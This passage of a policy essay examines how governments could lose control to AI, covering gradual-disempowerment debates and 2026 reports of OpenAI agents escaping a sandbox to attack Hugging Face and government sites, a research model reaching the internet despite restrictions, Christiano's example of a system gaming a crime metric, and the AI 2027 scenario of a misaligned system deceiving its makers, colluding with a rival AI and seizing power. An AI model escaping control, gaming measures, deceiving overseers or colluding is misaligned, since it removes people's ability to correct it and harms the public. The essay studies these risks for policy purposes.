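Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state could each weaken human influence over the others, rather than keep one another in check as many people expect. If AI took over most paid work and the government supported everyone with a monthly payment, people would lose their economic influence over the state, and the state would gain economic power over them. Companies could use their growing profits to lobby against limits on AI, as the tobacco industry did against limits on smoking. AI-written news and entertainment could make this arrangement seem natural.

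In a later essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics keep shifting the problem from one system to another. They say that the state will redistribute money if workers lose their bargaining power, and that democratic culture will restrain the state if it stops serving people. Each reply is reasonable, but the economy, the state and culture would all be coming to depend less on people at the same time.

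The sociologist Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like this one have a different flaw, which is that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ so much.

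Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to make protest less effective. Whether that happens depends partly on timing. Clerks and accountants who lose their jobs while human police officers still guard the streets will have votes, organising skills and some sympathy from the police, but protesters will be much weaker if governments automate their security forces first. The precedent of the machine-breakers is not very encouraging, since Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived.

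Differences between countries may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country that limited AI to preserve human influence would fall behind, and the strongest economies would then be in the places where people had the least say.

### When officials lose control too

The argument so far shows how citizens could lose influence over the state. But a government can ignore its citizens and still be decisive, meaning that its choices settle important outcomes on its territory. Saudi Arabia's rulers face no national elections, but they run the country. If AI made a government independent of taxpayers and soldiers, its leaders might control more than they did before.

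Kulveit and colleagues go further and describe a future in which high-level decisions are "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". Even if the state no longer needs the public, politicians lose effective control only if they become unable to correct or replace the systems that do the state's work. The evidence that a state can stop needing the public, such as the history of taxation and oil states, does little to show that politicians would lose this ability.

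Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one way this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019), an important forerunner of the gradual disempowerment argument. He observes that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for others. For example, it is easier to learn how to persuade a voter than how to help her work out what she wants. In his scenario, as machine learning improves, society becomes much better at pursuing the measurable goals, and its direction depends less on what people intended.

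Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 6,000. The interior minister tells an AI system to reduce recorded burglaries by 20%, to 4,800. The system could do this by preventing 2,000 burglaries, since victims would report 60% of the remaining 8,000. It could also reach 4,800 without preventing any burglaries, by making the reporting form so tiresome that only 48% of victims complete it. In both cases the system has followed her instruction, and she sees the same figure.

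She could catch this by surveying households about crimes they did not report. Christiano expects people to make corrections like that until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct unaided. They then automate the corrections too, again using goals that are easy to measure. Software running the household survey might learn to word its questions in a way that produces reassuring answers. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

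In Christiano's most dramatic example, military leaders issue an order and find it ignored. The example comes from the second half of the essay, where training has produced AI systems that try to expand their own influence, so it does not show that leaders could lose control without any AI seeking power. The burglary figures are a closer example, because the system only produced the result the minister measured.

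In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. He gave two reasons people might be unable to reverse it: they would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them. Only the second requires AI systems to resist. The first is the problem a benefits agency would face if it had let its assessors go, but across a whole society.

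### Was the state ever on our side?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control. He noted that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit such people. He saw no good reason to think that AI systems would collude against humans either, since systems in China and America are unlikely to cooperate much with each other. He thought it far more likely that many competing systems and owners would keep one another in check indefinitely.

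The point about collusion doesn't apply to the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which they say explicitly needs no coordinated attempt to gain power. Competition among separate companies and states drives it. Cowen's point about the individual is better, but a lone worker gets some protection from belonging to a group that employers and governments need. A bus company can easily replace one driver, but it cannot treat all its drivers terribly and still run buses. If it no longer needed any drivers, each of them would lose that protection.

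Other critics reject the assumption that institutions are "fairly aligned" with people today. They can point to a 2014 study in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If that is right, the public would have lost control before AI played any part.

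Duvenaud accepts much of this criticism, and told 80,000 Hours that people's control over their governments is already weak. He thinks governments still need people, which limits how badly they treat them. The criticism makes the danger look worse in one way, because if voters have little influence now, there is less to protect them once the state stops needing their work. It also weakens any plan that relies on today's legislatures to notice and fix the problem.

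### Would people still own everything?

The most detailed reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, agrees that wages could disappear but doubts that people as a whole would lose their economic power. Humans own the shares, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners, and if AI systems do earn something, governments can tax it. Owners could also have AI invest for them, so they would not need to understand the economy to keep their place in it. He expects far fewer people to own the wealth, which he considers a serious but separate danger.

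Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A co-author of the paper added that people who lose their savings today can usually still work, whereas people who live entirely on investments could be left with nothing. Ownership might also bring little influence. England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth and political connections at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

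Davidson suggests giving everyone capital once, making them invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new vote every year. That is better than a monthly payment that a government could cut before an election, but a later government could still seize the investments. The plan would be safest in countries where courts already protect property well.

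This debate matters more for citizens than for officials. A country could have a very equal distribution of shares and a government that couldn't direct its own software, or the reverse.

### Could leaders agree to hold back?

The third premise is that competition pushes governments to replace people. Davidson doubts that it would push leaders to give up their own power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would need to cooperate. They would have strong selfish reasons to do so, and truthful AI advisers to warn them.

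He compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between rivals. Suppose two countries decide each year whether to keep people in charge of their armed forces. If both do, each gets a benefit of 3. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a leader values next year compared with this year. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), because the country gets 4 this year and then 2 every year after the other side responds. Keeping the agreement is better whenever δ is more than one half, so even fairly short-sighted leaders could cooperate.

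But suppose that the first country to break the agreement gains a lead that its rival can never close, and so gets 4 every year. Breaking the agreement is then worth 4/(1 − δ), which is always more than the 3/(1 − δ) from keeping it, so the agreement fails however patient the leaders are. Davidson's optimism therefore depends on countries being able to notice when a rival cheats and then catch up. Arguing the other side, Davidson points out that a country might have to let a rival's AI inspect its training data and code, which it would probably refuse.

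Duvenaud cites the First World War as a disaster that people could see coming but failed to prevent. People who get good advice can still have conflicting interests. One of Duvenaud's co-authors replied to Davidson that cooperation can also fail because there is no obviously correct way to share its benefits.

### Would officials keep their power?

Davidson's main objection is that the people who formally control the state would keep control unless AI systems were misaligned. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, would lose power when they could ask a truthful system what was happening and tell it to stop. He guesses that outcomes in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved technical alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The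 estimate is rough and comes from a couple of days' work, but the reasoning behind it is strong.

Kulveit replied by citing the British king. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects tax in the monarch's name, and its history goes back to the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. Today the king has almost no such power, so formal authority can outlast effective control by centuries.

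Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs had good reason to give way gracefully. This seriously weakens the comparison, because Parliament wanted the king's power, whereas in this scenario no AI system wants the president's. Although the history of the monarchy is good evidence that a ruler can keep a title without control, it is poor evidence that this happens when nobody is trying to take over.

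Kulveit's better reply is that a government's AI could be "aligned" with particular people, such as the president, or with the institution. If it obeys the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist. If it serves the institution, it may not need any particular human's agreement, and officials end up approving its decisions as a formality. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the system's aims. He also asked why an AI serving the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

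Democracies already want something between Kulveit's two possibilities. An AI tax system should refuse, as an honest official would, if a minister tells it to audit her opponents, but it should follow the new law when parliament lawfully changes the tax code. As long as parliament can change the system's rules and check that the change has taken effect, people still have control, even though no single politician does. The danger Kulveit describes begins when the system resists lawful changes, or when nobody can tell whether it has adopted them. A well-aligned system should avoid both problems, so much of the argument about officials depends on how reliable alignment will be.

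Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that does what its developers want and handles conflicts among their wishes reasonably well. Davidson says he would worry much less about AI like that. One of Kulveit's coauthors suspects that the safest systems will perform worse, so competitors will choose riskier ones. In that case, misaligned AI would spread through ordinary purchasing decisions, even if developers knew how to build safe systems.

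Truthful advice may also be scarcer than Davidson hopes. In making the strongest case he could against his own view, he imagined companies selling AI that flattered customers and played down long-term risks, because customers preferred it. Employees and governments then came to believe the same reassuring claims. He found this "more convincing than I expected" but still unlikely, because companies would need truthful systems for work they could check. Duvenaud adds that governments may keep fully loyal AI for themselves and allow citizens only restricted versions. That would disadvantage citizens, but it would strengthen leaders, as Davidson predicts.

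### Is there time to respond?

Davidson thinks people could deal with gradual problems as they appear. An AI takeover or a coup might be too late to stop by the time it was obvious, so people need to work on those dangers in advance. A slow loss of influence would give people years to study it, with help from much better AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. As institutions delegate more, people lose the skills they would need to challenge decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. People would still have votes and formal authority, but they would understand the problem less the longer they waited. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a partial warning, since it lasted for years despite a simple error. But courts eventually helped stop it, which is some evidence for Davidson's view.

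*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, a government that handed its tax office to AI systems but kept enough trained staff to take it back would be in a very different position from one that kept too few, even if both offices ran identically.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures to track in the meantime, such as AI's share of national income, the complexity of new laws, and how much democratic decisions still affect outcomes. These would make Davidson's approach more practical, because people can respond to a slow change only if they can see it. None of the measures would show by itself whether officials could still correct a system, so governments would also have to test that directly.

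Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they see limits on AI's role mainly as a way to buy time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, defends their argument and says he knows of no good solutions either. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening of people's connection to the state, followed by a sudden coup or something similar. If he is right, waiting is riskier than Davidson suggests, because the gradual weakening would make a coup easier.

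### Would handing over be so bad?

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions, since humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern much better. He compares human involvement in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Duvenaud similarly compares it to bringing a child to work and letting them perform surgery, to explain why people who want to keep humans in charge will find it hard to win the argument.

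Under Chin and colleagues' looser definition of control, a government could hand a great deal over to AI and still be in control. If an AI system ran the hospitals better than the health ministry, and parliament could change the system's priorities or replace it, insisting on human managers would lead to more deaths for little benefit. The case for handing over the hospitals is much weaker if parliament could not take them back, because people would then be relying on the system to stay well aligned for as long as it ran, including through changes nobody had foreseen when they chose it.

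## What could a government do about AI systems that evade control?

A government could probably stop an AI system that it runs itself, if officials noticed the problem and could manage without the system for a while. Stopping a system on computers outside any responsible party's control would be much harder, because the government would first have to find the computers, and many would be abroad. If ministers had come to trust a misaligned system, they might never try to stop it. At the end of 2026, some governments require companies to report serious incidents, but the companies control nearly all the means of shutting systems down.

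In each case, a state needs roughly the same things in the same order. It has to notice the problem and identify the system responsible. Officials then need the legal power to act, a physical means of stopping the system and, if it runs on foreign computers, help from other countries. An early mistake can make the later steps useless. For example, a minister who wrongly blames a foreign army for an AI system's attack won't ask an AI company to shut the system down.

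### What AI systems have done so far

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with the backing of over 30 countries. They judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, but not at a level that would make one possible. They also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring. They disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control is.

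Part of that assessment has looked dated since July, when thousands of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, during a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November.

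According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, earlier signs had appeared on 4 July, when one of OpenAI's internal services broke down, and staff began treating this as a security incident the next day (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI later called the whole affair a "warning shot".

OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. On 16 September it published six reports of worrying behaviour and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases. Meta also disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

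California alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped at least 80 times and that the company disclosed only 28 of these escapes, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). The state says the agents broke into schools and city, state and federal agencies. No court has tested these claims yet, and the number of escapes reveals little about how serious each one was.

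None of the incidents OpenAI has described was a loss of control in the strict sense experts use, because the company could still regain control. The agents in the July attack depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could shut them down once it knew about the attack. But it is no longer safe to assume that a leading developer can keep its systems within the limits it sets, or that it will be the first to notice when they exceed those limits.

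### The pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot while working on a search exercise. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reported that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown should have ended it much sooner but failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

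Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had announced in August that staff would have to pause work immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. Under that rule, the model should have stopped within about 45 minutes.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its safety case, the evidence-based argument that the work was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). When this assumption proved wrong, the company decided to stop until it had closed the gap and tested the fix.

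In November, OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system called Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room breaks down, the most capable research models also stop, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This design is sensible because it doesn't leave those models running when Control Room fails.

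OpenAI described the pause as its own decision, and news reports at the time mentioned no government order. The public learned of the escape on 25 September, five days after it happened. It is unclear whether any government knew sooner.

Governments have some informal influence. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, with approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). But a request about customers does little to control a model that is still in training or testing, as the models were in July and September.

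OpenAI met the four-part test for effective control reasonably well in September. It could find out what the model had done and stop it, though slowly. A government would have had to ask the company to do both. The company did stop the model, at some commercial cost, and it has also held back models that needed more safety work. This counts against the idea that competition will always prevent developers from pausing.

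However, the state's knowledge depended on what OpenAI chose to tell it. When the company's staff disagree about whether to publish an incident, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

Giving a government department its own switch would not solve this by itself, because someone there would need to judge within minutes whether an odd message to a chatbot was a harmless fault or the start of an attack. OpenAI's own staff took much longer. A government might do better to require companies to have a switch, test it without warning, and insist on hearing about failures the same day.

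OpenAI accepts part of this. In September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training of this kind. In November it named four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from within the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). All four are private bodies, and their agreements include rules on publication, so a government that relied on them might still learn of a problem late.

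### Were these systems really rogue?

California's lawyers make a good case against calling the July agents "rogue". They say the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a faulty environment, and they dismiss "science fiction fantasies" about it. OpenAI said that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents therefore did the kind of thing they were asked to do, but attacked the wrong target. On this view, governments need better computer security and ordinary negligence law rather than plans for an AI revolt.

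In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised some of the earlier laboratory evidence. They compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and argued that both relied too much on striking anecdotes and on describing behaviour in human terms.

An AI system that escaped its developer's control might also struggle to keep running, because it would need powerful computers, and most of those are in data centres whose owners would notice unpaid bills. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI systems' success rate on tests of the skills needed for self-replication had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, but these were simplified tests in a controlled setting.

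OpenAI was careless, as the sceptics say, but carelessness is a common cause of disasters. The September case is also harder to dismiss, because nobody had asked that model to attack anything and it got past its restrictions a month after OpenAI had strengthened them. Summerfield's criticism applies less to the July attack, which had a real victim that noticed it.

Still, the systems in both incidents may have broken rules only to complete a task. The incidents are weak evidence that a system would try to gain lasting independence, a much more worrying possibility and the one experts disagree about most.

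A government can prepare without settling that disagreement. Suppose ministers think there is a 1% chance of an incident that would cost £100 billion, and that good preparation would halve the damage. Preparation would then be worth up to £500 million to them, far more than it costs to run exercises and keep a list of whom to call.

### A system the government runs

Suppose a tax ministry tells an AI agent to recover overdue tax, and the agent starts freezing bank accounts without authority. The ministry has the best chance of noticing because it owns the records. It could set an alarm for any action outside the agent's permissions, and account holders would complain within hours. But officials shouldn't rely on the agent's written reasoning to explain its actions, because research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual motives, according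 to Fortune.

If the ministry has 50 agents from several suppliers, and they pass work to one another, then to find the one responsible, investigators need a record of which agent took each action and on whose instructions. Without it, they might switch off the agent that sent the order to the banks and miss the one that decided to send it.

The ministry already has the legal power to stop its own software, unless it has signed that power away in a contract. It also has the physical means, because it can cancel the agent's access to the banks even if it can't reach the model itself. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. A government that runs many agents on a shared platform could stop them the same way.

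The ministry may need foreign help if a supplier runs the model abroad, but the contract can usually provide for that. The ministry cannot, however, quickly set up a way to collect tax without the agent. Armed forces face a different problem, since an autonomous weapon could do irreversible harm before anyone had time to stop it.

Most governments have the laws and basic means to respond to this kind of incident. They are more likely to lack good records and trained staff who could take over the work.

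### A system on computers nobody responsible controls

A system that had copied itself to stolen or anonymously rented computers would be much harder to stop. No developer could switch it off, and no contract would give a government access to it. There is no well-documented case of an advanced AI system surviving this way for long.

Victims and outside researchers would probably be the first to notice an AI system evading control. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. In September the research organisation Transluce said an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, and OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn reported it. Governments could make better use of such early signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies to AI the idea of "indications and warning", which intelligence agencies use to spot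 an attack while someone is still preparing it.

#### Establishing what is responsible

A cyberattack by an escaped AI system could look very much like one by a hostile state. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played the US president's most senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes working out who or what was behind the attack as a key problem, because the answer would shape the response abroad.

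Washington might not know who was responsible if the agents attacked American power companies from computers in China. If it believed that Beijing had ordered the attack, it might retaliate. If it believed that an AI system had escaped from a company in California, it would want China's help to trace the computers. Advisers might have to recommend retaliation or cooperation before they were sure, and China would have reasons to doubt an American claim that nobody was to blame.

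#### Legal powers

Reporting laws can help officials make that judgement by showing them which systems have recently gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports.

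| Place | Duty to report AI incidents | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| California | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No dedicated shutdown power; the state can ask a court for an order |
| European Union | First report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
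| United States (federal bill) | Within 15 days (proposed) | The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown (proposed) |

These deadlines are long compared with the incidents. The July attack was over in two and a half days, so a company could have reported it 12 days later and still met a 15-day limit. The EU code sets shorter deadlines for the worst cases, giving signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

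Gaps in what the law covers are a bigger problem than speed. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had no duty to report the July attack. The heading of California's complaint cites the state's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than SB 53. EU law largely exempts research on models that companies have not yet put on the market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the main model in the July attack.

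Companies also use more than one definition of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's approach to the legal requirements, but OpenAI keeps a separate internal framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. An official who reads a company's safety report needs to know which definition it uses.

The American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has similar gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. It would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order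 could be fined $20 million a day.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that companies offer to others. It excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast also reports that the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that requirement could exempt a new model when people know least about it.

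In late November the bill was still in committee. A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own rules on incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

Even a perfect version of the Kill Switch Act would do little about a system that had already escaped to unknown computers, because the department would have no operator to order or fine. The government would have to rely on broader powers. A 1934 law lets American presidents take control of communications networks in a war or national emergency, and a 2003 act lets British ministers have networks restricted to protect public safety. Neither law was written with AI in mind, and closing a network would cut off hospitals and banks along with the AI system.

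#### Physical means

Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three drastic options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and worldwide. It could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI to fight the rogue system. His preliminary study leaves out more local measures, which a government would surely try first.

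All three have serious drawbacks. Other nuclear powers might mistake a high-altitude explosion for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse could also destroy equipment that people need to stay alive, such as the controls of water and power systems.

Shutting down the internet is difficult because nobody runs it from one place. Its engineers wanted it to survive the loss of individual parts. iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary of the RAND study, reports more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 undersea cables. Switching off the 13 root servers, which help computers find websites by name, would not immediately stop machines from communicating if they already had each other's numerical addresses.

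The AI option could be either "digital vermin", simple programs that would multiply and compete with the rogue system for computing power, or a "hunter-killer" that would find and destroy it. A more capable rogue system might outwit the vermin, and a hunter-killer would need so much freedom to act that it could escape control too.

A simple model shows why partial measures might fail. Suppose a rogue system doubles its number of copies every day, and each day the authorities then remove a share r of them. The number of copies changes each day by a factor of

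2 × (1 − r).

The number of copies falls only if the removal rate, r, is more than one half. Starting from 10,000 copies, a removal rate of 90% would eliminate the system in about six days. At 40%, the number of copies would grow to more than 60,000 in ten days. A single raid that removed 90% of the copies would set the system back by little more than three days.

The model assumes that the AI system can always find new computers, but an advanced system needs scarce and expensive chips, and cloud companies could check who was renting them. If that limited the system to doubling once a month, ordinary police work might be enough. Governments could therefore improve their chances a lot by making suitable computers harder to get anonymously, which is far cheaper than anything on Vermeer's list.

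Governments could also make the system's targets harder to damage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, discusses another RAND paper about trying to protect infrastructure even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If this worked, it would also protect against criminals and hostile states that used an obedient AI. It would be difficult, as the essay's title says. Protection against weaker systems is more realistic, and power companies and hospitals need it anyway because of human hackers.

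Governments could also try to prevent AI systems from evading control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to better secure model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. If neither the system nor a thief can copy those files, the system cannot run elsewhere.

#### Cooperation abroad

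Most of these measures need several countries to act at once. If American and European cloud companies removed every copy they found but companies in other regions did nothing, the system could spread again from those regions.

China has begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security risks among the dangers officials should monitor. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

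In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be valuable in the situation RAND's participants faced, if people on both sides answered quickly and believed what they heard. But neither country is likely to share details of its best models, so an American official might struggle to prove that an attack came from an escaped system.

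### A misaligned system that ministers trust

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a misaligned system could gain a government's trust. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By autumn 2027, its latest system, Agent-4, does most of that research and has its own goals. Staff find signs that it is misaligned, but no proof. After someone leaks their concerns to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using it.

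The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 running because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a more capable successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's excellent advice for civilian and military decisions. The American and Chinese systems then secretly make a deal. They build a new system, supposedly to enforce a treaty between the two countries, but it serves the AIs' aims and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that it has been deceiving its makers. The company shuts it down and builds systems that people can understand better, though a very small group then holds enormous power.

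Kokotajlo and colleagues did not mean this as a firm prediction. They later explained that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such powerful AI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In December 2025 they released a new model, in which coding is fully automated several years later than in their original one, and they have kept revising their dates.

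The timing matters less than whether the sequence of events makes sense. The committee's decision is the most convincing part of the story. Officials have incomplete evidence, a close rival and an extremely useful system, all of which have real parallels. OpenAI's decision to pause in September is a modest reason for hope, but the company had clear proof of a fault and lost only 11 days, whereas the committee would have to give up its best researcher on a suspicion.

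The later steps require much more. Agent-5 must remain loyal to Agent-4's aims, deceive many capable people for years and never make a serious mistake. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, another online essay, notes that an early misaligned system would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to ensure its successors kept its goals. If it couldn't, it might try to escape. Either course would give people some chance to catch it.

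In this situation the state would have ample legal power. A president could cancel the contract and send engineers to disconnect the machines, but officials would see little reason to do so. Unlike the flood-defence system, which left out a good option by accident, a misaligned adviser would choose what to leave out and could adjust its story when someone asked questions. If a policy failed, the adviser could plausibly blame a human department.

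Tests would provide only limited protection, because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Checking a system's advice against another developer's system would help, unless the first system had helped to train the second. Foreign governments might notice what a government captured by its AI systems had missed. But in *AI 2027*, the US and Chinese governments each trust their own systems, so neither can warn the other.

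*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that a kill switch could be very useful against a weaker system, but that a superintelligence could probably prevent people from pressing it. A government therefore has the best chance of stopping a misaligned adviser early, when the system controls little and the signs of misalignment are still ambiguous.

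## Could AI make governments stronger instead?

AI could make governments stronger, and a government that refuses to use it could also lose control. Leaders could use AI to give orders that take effect across a whole bureaucracy at once, and agencies may need it to keep up with companies and citizens who already have it. But AI strengthens leaders only if they can tell whether it is doing what they asked. Otherwise, they may have less control over what the state does, even if AI allows it to do more.

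### Orders that take effect

When Dwight Eisenhower won the US presidency in 1952, Harry Truman predicted that the general would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein, a law professor and former federal employee, tells this story in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) to argue that the real limits on presidential power have always been practical. The federal government has nearly three million employees, who can delay an order, misread it or never hear about it.

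Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, compare these officials to ballast, because their numbers and long service make the government hard to turn. A president who wants different behaviour has to persuade or replace tens of thousands of people. If AI systems did the work, the president could far more easily replace them or change their instructions. Schneier and Sanders warn that a single changed prompt could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group over another.

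A lawful government could benefit just as much. Suppose a new minister wants emergency payments to go first to families about to lose their homes. If 8,000 caseworkers process the claims, she has to write guidance, train them and wait for old habits to fade, which might take a year. Software could apply the new rule to every claim within a week. That would be a large gain in what Mann called infrastructural power.

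Rozenshtein thinks AI could go further and act as a president's "cognitive proxy". Presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and left the rest to officials. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could predict what the president would want on a wetlands permit or an organic food label, and check every memo against that prediction. He believes today's tools could do this, though his real example is more modest. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

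In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars describe what the public would lose. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, and some have leaked evidence of abuses, such as those at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. They also work slowly enough for a court to step in. AI agents built for obedience and secrecy would do none of this by default. The scholars accept that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

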